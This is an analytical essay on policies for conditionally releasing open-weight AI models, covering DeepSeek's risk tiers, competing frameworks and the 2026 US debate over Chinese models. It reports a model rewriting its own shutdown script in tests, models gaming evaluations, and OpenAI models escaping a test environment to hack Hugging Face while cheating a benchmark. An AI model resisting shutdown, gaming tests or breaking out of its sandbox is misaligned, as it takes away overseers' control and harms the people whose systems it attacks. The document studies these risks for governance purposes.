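Thinking Machines decides for itself what its evidence supports. In *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose giving outsiders more say. They object that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They note that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high CBRN risk, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on an overall index. They admit that the index does not measure the risks Anthropic was worried about. R1 may therefore have been much less dangerous, and the example is better evidence that companies follow inconsistent rules than that the two models were equally dangerous.

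Under the proposal, a model's openness would depend on how well its developer had shown it to be safe. Government AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links precise safety claims to evidence. Most models could remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it through a verified-access programme, much as they apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could use the model without handling its weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would not release the model.

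The proposal does not set the thresholds, and experts may struggle to agree on them. It describes two reports on AI and biology, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that current AI could not fully automate the creation of a biological threat. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised tools for tasks such as protein design, while RAND studied general language models and was much more worried. Institutes that relied on different reports might set very different thresholds.

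Demanding proof of safety also favours large developers. A company with a profitable closed model can afford outside testers, lawyers and a monitored API. A university group may be unable to afford any of these, and *Beyond the Binary* itself says that controlled access requires continuing investment. The group's model might then stay on a university server while a large company sells something similar. A strict demand for proof would also amount to a ban, since no number of tests can prove that nobody will ever find a harmful use for a model.

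Defenders of tiers can answer that the expensive requirements apply only to frontier models, which few small groups can afford to train. This is true of general models, but a small team could fine-tune an existing open model on virology data at modest cost and produce something more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. An exemption for small developers would let that model escape the requirements. It would be better for public institutes to pay for the tests and run the sandboxes, and for the standard to be a tolerable level of risk instead of proof of safety.

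Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, has three zones and leaves most decisions to developers. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it.

A companion framework defines yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, for areas such as hacking and biological threats. To decide where a model falls, the developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could do with it, and how well society could absorb the harm. Because downloaded copies aren't monitored, an open model crosses a line at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. The developer judges all four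 factors together, without a formula. This is reasonable when the evidence is poor, but it leaves a developer that wants to publish plenty of room to decide in favor of publishing. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, also has an incentive to publish.

| | Thinking Machines | *Beyond the Binary* | Tse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers restrictions | Material added risk, or an unprepared ecosystem | A model exceeds a safety threshold | A model crosses a yellow or red line |
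| Who decides | The company | The developer, using thresholds from safety institutes and experts; governments enforce the rules | The developer's risk committees, with outside audits for the most capable models |
| Evidence required | Internal and external tests, and worst-case fine-tuning | Tests based on specific threats, possibly set out in a safety case | Simulated tampering, audits with full access to the weights, and comparison with existing models |
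| Access between closed and downloadable | Monitored API, hosted fine-tuning, vetted defenders | Downloads for approved researchers, sandboxes | API, gated access, vetted researchers and auditors, downloads for approved users |

All three schemes depend on tests that may miss some of a model's abilities. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that does badly on a test for this reason would be placed in too open a tier. The developer can correct this mistake if the model is hosted. Worst-case fine-tuning makes hidden abilities more likely to show, which is a good reason to require it before publishing weights. Under the framework, a change in release method is also a reason to test again, so good results for a hosted version would not be enough to justify offering the weights for download.

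### A biology model under each scheme

Suppose a medium-sized company builds Curlew, a model for vaccine research. With its refusals removed, Curlew can help someone with basic laboratory training grow a dangerous virus, and it does this better than any open model. Assume it exceeds a safety institute's threshold and crosses the yellow line for biology but not the red one.

| Situation | Thinking Machines | *Beyond the Binary* | Tse and colleagues |
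|---|---|---|---|
| Curlew is well ahead of other open models | Host it with monitoring, perhaps for vetted laboratories first | Let approved researchers download it | Yellow zone: offer an API or gated access while assessing the weights |
| A rival publishes an equally capable model | Probably publish, unless Curlew is easier to misuse | Keep the restrictions | Unclear |
| DNA suppliers start screening every order | Reconsider publishing | Keep the restrictions until the institute changes its threshold | Possibly move to the green zone |
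| New tests show that Curlew crosses the red line | Narrow the access | Approved researchers only, or no release | Suspend the release |

None of the schemes would let the public download Curlew at first, but they differ in how they would give a vaccine laboratory access. *Beyond the Binary* would let the laboratory's scientists keep a copy and run it on confidential data. Thinking Machines' approach would more likely have them send that data to a hosted model. The download is more useful to the laboratory but riskier for everyone else, because a single careless employee could leak the weights. UK Biobank is only a partial precedent, because leaked medical records harm the people in them, whereas leaked weights would give everyone the model's abilities.

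The schemes differ most after a rival publishes a similar model. Thinking Machines compares the risk with existing open models, so the rival's release makes Curlew look safer. A threshold set by an institute does not change. Tse and colleagues use both kinds of test. Curlew would add less risk than before but would still be over the yellow line, and they do not say which should take priority. Developers will often face this situation, so the framework should include a rule for it.

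Filtering would not help much with Curlew, because the knowledge that makes it dangerous is also what vaccine researchers need. Tse and colleagues mention a method that could suit it better, which is to train a model so that selected abilities sit in separate modules that the developer can withhold at release. The company could then publish most of Curlew and give the virology module only to approved laboratories. So far researchers have demonstrated this only in small models.

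## DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind V3 and R1, published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The policy sorts the company's models into tiers by how dangerous each could be in four areas, and sets conditions for publishing the weights in each tier. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Guancha, describes this as the first time DeepSeek had put in writing when it would withhold a model's weights.

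DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by the next day. Guancha noticed the removal but gives no reason for it, and worked from a copy that users had saved. DeepSeek may be correcting or reconsidering the policy, so its current status is uncertain.

### Two channels and four kinds of risk

DeepSeek begins by defending open weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng, 2026) lists its reasons: publishing weights speeds up research, helps the economy, lets outsiders check how a model behaves and lets users keep their data on their own machines. DeepSeek also argues that defenders can adapt open models to their needs instead of all depending on one closed system that might fail. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the company wants to manage the risks of publishing weights while keeping these benefits, and does not treat openness itself as a risk.

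People can use DeepSeek's models through its website and API, or download the weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that hosting a model and releasing its weights need separate approvals. DeepSeek therefore can't treat a successful hosted launch as proof that releasing the weights would also be safe.

Before either kind of release, DeepSeek tests the model in four areas:

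- Cyberattack: whether the model could carry out large-scale attacks on computer systems.
- Chemical and biological harm: whether it makes such weapons easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use.
- Harmful manipulation: whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway people who make important decisions.
- Loss of control: whether humans might no longer be able to steer, modify or shut it down reliably. Warning signs include a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals.

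The EU's Code of Practice names almost the same four areas but also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither list includes sexual images of real people, which Kapoor and colleagues considered one of the clearest added harms of open models. A model could therefore pass all of DeepSeek's tests and still cause harm that the tiers do not measure.

In each area, DeepSeek asks, in order, whether the model can do the harmful thing, whether it is inclined to, and whether the safeguards available in that channel can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception to illustrate the difference between the first two questions. A model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so is in a different position from one that has that tendency.

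How much that difference matters depends on who causes the harm. A model's inclinations are central if the danger is that it resists shutdown by itself, but they matter much less if a criminal wants help with a virus, because the criminal can download the weights and train the model to cooperate.

DeepSeek can filter requests and answers on its own servers, but these safeguards don't come with the weights. Whenever it plans to publish a model, it therefore tests the model again with those safeguards switched off.

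Testing a model without its filters is a sensible minimum, but it is weaker than what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A model without filters still refuses some requests because it was trained to. OpenAI removed these refusals by fine-tuning before it measured the model's abilities. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention fine-tuning of this kind. Without it, DeepSeek could mistake a model's refusal to answer for an inability to do so.

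### How the tiers work

DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. It compares them separately in each risk area and ignores overall rankings, because a model that is mediocre in general may be outstanding at one dangerous task.

If s is the model's score in one risk area, o(t) is the score of the best open-weight model on date t, and f(t) is that of the leading closed models, then the tiers are roughly

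L1: s < o(t)

L2: o(t) ≤ s < f(t)

L3: s ≥ f(t)

The formula makes the comparison look more exact than it is. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and has no fixed numerical limits.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, completed tests without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
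| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) gives the same outline. For L2 models, DeepSeek also prefers mitigations that keep working after release, which can include filtering the training data.

A red-line analysis is an assessment of how close the model comes to a level of risk that DeepSeek would not accept. The company takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports that the four areas have five kinds of red line, each of which depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains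 after mitigation.

To estimate that risk, DeepSeek judges how likely and severe each harm is and explains how uncertain the estimate is. Cheng reports that the record must also include how much the release would add to existing risk and how it contributes to the cumulative risk from successive releases. The cumulative figure is a useful addition to the usual test of marginal risk because it gives evaluators a reason to notice a danger that has grown through many small releases.

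If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not go ahead with the release. Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists three options: pause the release, use a different version of the model, or remove its dangerous abilities.

An internal AI ethics committee decides whether to publish an L2 or L3 model. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it considers this necessary. It also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

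### A model that is weak in biology and strong in hacking

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Plover, which has little knowledge of biology but is excellent at finding and exploiting software flaws. The scores below are invented.

| Risk area | Best open-weight model | Leading closed model | Plover | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 60 | 80 | 83 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 55 | 75 | 48 | L1 |
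| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 70 | 51 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 62 | 77 | 64 | L2 |

Plover's average score is 61.5, against 75.5 for the leading closed model, so an overall ranking would not flag it as a frontier model. Separate tiers reveal its hacking ability. A poor biology score doesn't offset that ability, because anyone who downloads the weights can use it. The strictest tier therefore determines what happens to the weights.

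DeepSeek first considers the hosted service. Its evaluators find that Plover can break into company networks and will usually try when asked, but that filters catch nearly all such requests. The company decides the remaining risk is acceptable and puts Plover on its website and API.

It then considers the weights. With the filters off, Plover attacks whatever network it is told to. Suppose the red line is a model that lets a small criminal group break into well-defended companies, and that Plover succeeds in one attempt out of ten. An evaluator might see a comfortable margin in a 90% failure rate. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

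1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The margin therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluators assume an attacker can make. A company that wants to publish could assume a single attempt, while a cautious company would assume as many as a criminal has the resources to make. If failed attempts alert the target, the true number is somewhere in between.

DeepSeek decides that the margin is too small. It could keep Plover as a hosted model, or retrain it without the hacking material and test it again. If the retrained version scores 72 in cyberattack, it is now L2 in that area, and releasing the weights no longer requires a documented margin. Release still requires a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. The committee might ask for a staged release, starting with security companies that can look for abilities the evaluators missed.

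If DeepSeek publishes the weights, it also publishes a model card. Besides giving the usual technical details and describing the training data, the company must use the card to confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why it is releasing the model. This is more documentation than any of the G7's four labels requires, but DeepSeek can keep its detailed analysis of the margin internal.

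### The shutdown tests

Leaving the filters on can change an evaluation's results. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a model version from August, and Concordia published its report on 25 November 2026, eight days before the policy appeared. In one experiment, the evaluators gave the model an opportunity to interfere with a script for shutting it down, both with and without the provider's safeguards. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite the script 40% of the time without the safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

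The safeguards prevented about 70% of the attempts, but someone running downloaded weights would not have them. Testing only the hosted version would therefore have badly understated how often the downloadable version interferes with its own shutdown.

These rates bear mainly on DeepSeek's second question, about inclination. If a model often interferes with its own shutdown in a simple test, evaluators have good reason to try harder ones. But the rates do not show that V4-Pro could escape human control in ordinary use, since rewriting a script in a test is much easier than surviving on the internet while people try to stop it. ChinaTechNews also does not report how many runs the percentages are based on.

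In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group considered the safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model better than those in earlier ones. But the group also found that the model could disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

DeepSeek deserves credit for paying for an evaluation with unflattering results. But Concordia is only partly independent, because it was working for DeepSeek and had co-written the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red lines. That makes it less likely to notice if those red lines are in the wrong place. A second evaluator with a different method would be a better check than more tests by Concordia.

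### Where the policy leaves DeepSeek free

The policy's best feature is that DeepSeek assesses each danger separately, so its tiers direct effort to the areas where a model is strong. A rule based on training compute would treat Plover the same as an equally large model for writing poetry, and a rule based on overall ability might not cover Plover at all.

L1 may be the weakest tier in practice. Because the reference models change as companies release new ones, Plover would drop from L3 to L1 in cyberattack if another company released an open model that scored 85. DeepSeek would then no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval for that area. The general rule against unacceptable risk would still apply, but nobody would have to do the analysis most likely to show that Plover broke it. A simple remedy would be to require a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level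 of ability, whatever others have already published.

L2 also covers a wide range. The strongest closed models can now break into hardened test networks unaided, so an open model slightly behind them would be L2 even if it were far more dangerous than anything people can currently download. Only L3 requires the documented margin. For L2, DeepSeek must do the red-line analysis, but the published conditions do not specify how far below the line the model must be.

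The problem at L3 is that DeepSeek itself sets the margin, measures it and keeps the record. ChinaTechNews reports that the company does not promise to publish its full analyses for top-tier models, and that organisations subject to the EU AI Act may still have to run their own tests before using the weights in high-risk applications. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what Plover almost managed to do would help attackers. But DeepSeek could show the full record to an outside auditor and publish the auditor's verdict, as Tse and colleagues recommend for the most capable models.

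The committee only partly substitutes for an auditor. DeepSeek requires its evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which makes it harder for a product manager to make an unfavorable result look better. But the committee makes the final decision, and it includes members of the product and operations teams, so people who depend on a launch can help decide whether it happens. Its outside experts attend only by invitation.

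Cheng reports that DeepSeek counts its licence and acceptable-use terms among the safeguards for open weights, and that they should cover the harms in the policy. But DeepSeek's current MIT licence restricts no uses, so it offers no protection against misuse. Adding a ban on harmful uses would drop the model to the lowest of the G7's tiers and do little to stop an anonymous attacker. DeepSeek would therefore do better to keep the MIT licence and rely on the decision about whether to publish.

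### Why a self-imposed rule can still matter

A sceptic could conclude that DeepSeek has promised only to do what it thinks best. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit, and Guancha asks how DeepSeek will rate its next important model and how much of the decision it will disclose. No outside body can punish DeepSeek for ignoring its policy, and the company removed the text from its website within a day.

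But a written procedure changes what DeepSeek has to do to release a dangerous model. Instead of worried staff having to persuade their managers to make an exception, managers need a red-line analysis and the approval of a named committee, and anyone who skips these steps breaks a rule that colleagues can point to. If DeepSeek releases its next flagship without stating the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, outsiders will also be able to see that it did not follow the policy. They can check this against saved copies of the document even if DeepSeek never puts it back online.

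Restraint also matters more from a leading developer than from one that is behind, because attackers can't download an equivalent model elsewhere. It keeps the standard from rising for competitors who judge their own releases against the best open model.

DeepSeek's example may make it easier for other Chinese companies to be cautious. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights. The three companies made their promises separately, and any of them could break its promise, but each loses fewer customers by waiting to publish weights if the others wait too.

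DeepSeek's strictest rule, the one for L3 models, may be the least informative test of its sincerity. *Open Weight Durability* predicted that a Chinese laboratory that overtook the best closed models would stop publishing its weights for commercial reasons, and L3 begins at almost the same point. If DeepSeek keeps an L3 model private, the decision will be consistent with both its safety policy and a wish to earn money from a model that nobody else can match. Refusing to publish an L2 model would be better evidence of sincerity, because a company that makes its name through open releases has the most to gain from publishing at that level.

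The policy makes DeepSeek's future releases harder for users to predict. A hospital outside China that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines can keep the version it has, but a later model may be available only through the company's API. The hospital would then have to send patient data to DeepSeek or use an older or less capable model. Linking release to risk therefore disadvantages people who have done nothing dangerous. That is justified for a model like Plover, but not for one that DeepSeek withholds only to protect its income.

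### What Beijing might do

China's government could also restrict the release of weights, whatever DeepSeek's committee decides. So far, much of the visible activity on AI safety in China has been voluntary. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments, according to a January 2025 commentary by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. DeepSeek's policy turns such general promises into a procedure for particular models.

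The authorities' caution has also discouraged openness about risk. DIGITIMES cites a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an earlier evaluation of frontier risks, whose scope and timing remained unknown. Experts told DIGITIMES that officials are alert to threats from AI and that companies keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly publish risk assessments, partly to help raise money. Publishing the policy and commissioning a public report from Concordia were therefore significant steps. Removing the policy looks like a return to keeping quiet about risk, although no evidence links the removal to the government.

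*China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025) offers a way to think about future restrictions. It argues that Chinese policy has moved in cycles since 2017, with leaders favouring growth and flexible rules when they feel the country is behind in technology, so that companies can catch up, and reasserting control when they feel strong. The analysis places DeepSeek's rise at a turning point in this cycle because it restored the leadership's confidence.

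On this account, open releases could be at greater risk if Chinese models succeed than if they fail. While Chinese models trail the best American ones, publishing weights attracts users and outside developers and gives up little strategic advantage. Once a Chinese model leads in hacking or another sensitive field, officials may see its weights as an asset that rivals should not get for free. A serious attack that used a Chinese open model against Chinese companies or infrastructure would give officials another reason to intervene, regardless of which country is ahead.

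The pattern is a weak basis for predicting when this might happen. The control that Carnegie describes was largely ideological, and a government that censors chatbots at home may not object to foreigners downloading the models. Open weights also give Chinese companies influence abroad. Restrictions would put that influence at risk just as American politicians are debating their own limits on Chinese models.

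If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to keep a frontier model private, outsiders might not be able to tell. An L3 decision by DeepSeek's committee would have the same visible result, and the record that could distinguish the two would be inside the company.

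## The 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese open models

In 2026, officials in Washington discussed how to stop American companies from using model weights published by Chinese companies. The discussion began with one model, Kimi K3, and soon involved most of the American technology industry. Beijing could also one day stop Chinese companies from publishing weights.

### From Kimi K3 to the industry letter

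The complaints predate K3. In a memo on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models through distillation, which means training their own models on those models' outputs. The memo singled out China, Matt O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

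Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, and RedMonk estimated its price at about half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived earlier attempts within the administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese developers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", as an essay in Lawfare recounts.

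The administration was divided. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Officials that week defended open weights in general while accusing Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

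Moonshot did not release K3's weights until 27 July, so nobody outside the company could download the model during these arguments. Stopping the release would still have mattered for eleven days, but American officials had no authority over Moonshot.

On 24 July a coalition that Fortune (2026) described as led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter to policymakers. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. In the letter, which does not mention China, they asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions on open models". They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace.

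OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the letter's first signatories. RedMonk reports that OpenAI and Google signed a day later and that the total soon reached 235 signatories, but Anthropic did not sign. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Amazon also signed. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", though Fortune (2026) noted that he did not directly oppose a ban.

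Most of these positions match the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese alternatives. Tom's Hardware observed in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that no original signatory sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta's Muse Spark arguably was one. OpenAI's and Google's support is harder to explain by commercial interest, but they gave up little by signing because the letter did not commit anyone to publish weights.

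### From a ban to disclosure

After the industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's summary. Its August AI framework relied on voluntary cooperation from developers and left out open models, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

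Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had been investigating since April and had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, why they used Chinese models. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairs acknowledged that such models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

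In a report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees' chairs consider AI models harder to deal with because people can rename and adapt them, then build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

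The comparison with Huawei is stronger on tracing than on replacement. The chairs say that replacing a model can take months, whereas replacing foreign equipment took years. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer cuts off the buyer. The longer-term worry is that companies will come to rely on the next version, and that its terms will be worse. The chairs point to new licences, such as K3's, that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

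The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, a much narrower restriction than the ban officials discussed in July. The chairs want American developers of open models to have access to federal computing resources, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

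Two days before the report came out, Reuters revealed that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed an even milder measure, which would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) said it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. By early December, no general ban had followed, and disclosure remained a proposal.

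### Safety, trade and distillation

American critics object to Chinese open models for several reasons, only some of which concern openness. The table shows whether each reason would apply equally to an American open model and whether public weights make the problem worse.

| Concern | Applies equally to an American open model? | Do public weights make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model for attacks | Yes | Yes, because nobody can monitor private copies |
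| The model contains hidden flaws or political bias | Partly | No, because outsiders can test the weights |
| Users' data reaches China | No | No, because users can run the model themselves |
| American companies depend on Chinese suppliers | No | Partly: the model spreads more easily, but nobody can switch off existing copies |
| The developer copied an American model | Only if that developer did the same | Partly: copying happens earlier, but publication gives everyone the result |

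Only the first row gives a strong reason to make openness depend on capability. The Council on Foreign Relations drew a similar distinction during the dispute, noting that officials in Washington were worried about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open, and that nobody there was trying to ban open weights as such.

Some evidence supports the second concern. The security company CrowdStrike, cited in a Just Security essay, found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This is a good reason to test models before using them in government networks. But CrowdStrike signed the industry letter, so it evidently did not see the finding as a reason to restrict open models generally.

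The dispute over distillation is mainly about trade and property. The House chairs say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models. RedMonk called the July accusations unsubstantiated. The industry letter defended distillation as a common technique but accepted targeted legal action against unlawful extraction. Such action and better checks on accounts would address the copying more directly than a ban on using the finished model, though a ban could still make copying less profitable by closing off American customers.

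Some of the proposed measures had little to do with safety. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the administration to blacklist Chinese companies to protect investment in American frontier AI. Blacklisting them might be sound industrial policy, but it would leave an equally dangerous American open model available.

### The case against tying openness to capability

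A person can accept that strong open models are dangerous and still think that restricting them would be worse. A rule that tightens as models improve would take the most capable ones from the public first. People would then have to rent them from a few companies, which could raise prices, refuse customers or make the same mistake for millions of users at once. Governments could control access by giving orders to those companies.

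The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 shows how quickly users can lose access to a model. The government lifted its controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. If that is right, a government is less able to restrict any one supplier when there are many.

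Open weights let many people run and adapt a model, but only a few companies can afford to train its successor, and they may stop publishing weights. The policy writer Dean Ball goes further, arguing that open weights discourage investment in frontier models and that a world dominated by open models would end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models. So far investors have kept funding closed laboratories on a huge scale despite cheap open competitors.

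Research would suffer because scientists who could download only weaker models would be studying the ones that matter least for safety. *Beyond the Binary* proposes approved access for researchers, but this would help established laboratories more than people without an institution to vouch for them.

Restricting open models could also make a country depend on another country's models. Another Just Security essay argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model and will build on whatever open models exist. If American companies stopped publishing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones, as many already have. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models rose from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in mid-2026. OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices, and many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy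 directly, so the share of the whole market is probably much lower, but the shift toward Chinese models is still clear.

This argument applies to limits on American releases. A ban on Chinese models would reduce dependence on China but leave American companies with fewer open models to choose from. Axios warned in July that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. The House chairs and the industry coalition disagree about many other things, but both want the government to support American open models.

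The last objection is that one country's restraint achieves little if others publish anyway. Suppose the United States keeps a dangerous American model private, and four Chinese companies can match it within months. If each has a 50% chance of publishing and decides independently, the chance that all four hold back is

0.5⁴ = 0.0625

In this example, the restriction prevents public release only about 6% of the time. Otherwise it delays release, which has some value if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

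The result depends heavily on the four companies deciding independently, because one order from Beijing could stop them all. Uren reported in July that China was considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models. The same month, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not decided how to balance these goals. DeepSeek's policy suggests that some companies might also hold back voluntarily. American restraint is therefore more useful than it looks if it makes Chinese restraint more likely, but nobody has shown that it would.

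### The attack on Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need models they control. Their best-known example comes from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let the attacker run code on a server. The attacker then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

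Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the attack. Staff then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They sent material from the log to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

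The team switched to Z.AI's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own servers. The staff used it to reconstruct the attack in hours, when such work usually takes days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company's systems. Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis that followed the attack's detection, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the model had helped detect it.

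When it published this account, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the attack came from OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and exploited a previously unknown flaw while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The incident supports the letter's claim that closed models are not automatically safe. But it does not support letting anyone download models of that strength, because it also shows what they can do when control fails.

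The incident shows that safeguards on hosted models can block a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that an open model can be used instead. One case can't show how often this happens or that open weights were the only solution. A provider could have approved Hugging Face's security team in advance and given it a less restricted version, although the team would still have had to send sensitive data to another company.

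GLM-5.2 did the job even though it was well behind the best closed models at hacking. The incident is therefore a good argument for keeping models of that level available, but a weak one for publishing something as strong as GPT-6 Astra. Running the model was also easier for Hugging Face than it would be for most victims, because the company had suitable hardware and knew how to use it.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Sacks went further, writing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. But attackers can make the same requests, so a company that removes its filters for everybody helps them as well as defenders. Approving defenders individually would meet their needs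 with less risk.

### The case for restriction

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. On this view, only the decision made before release can reliably limit the risk.

The House chairs give an example of how fast dangerous abilities can spread. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered that model too dangerous for general release. According to the chairs, anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The American developer competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology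 found Zhipu's model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

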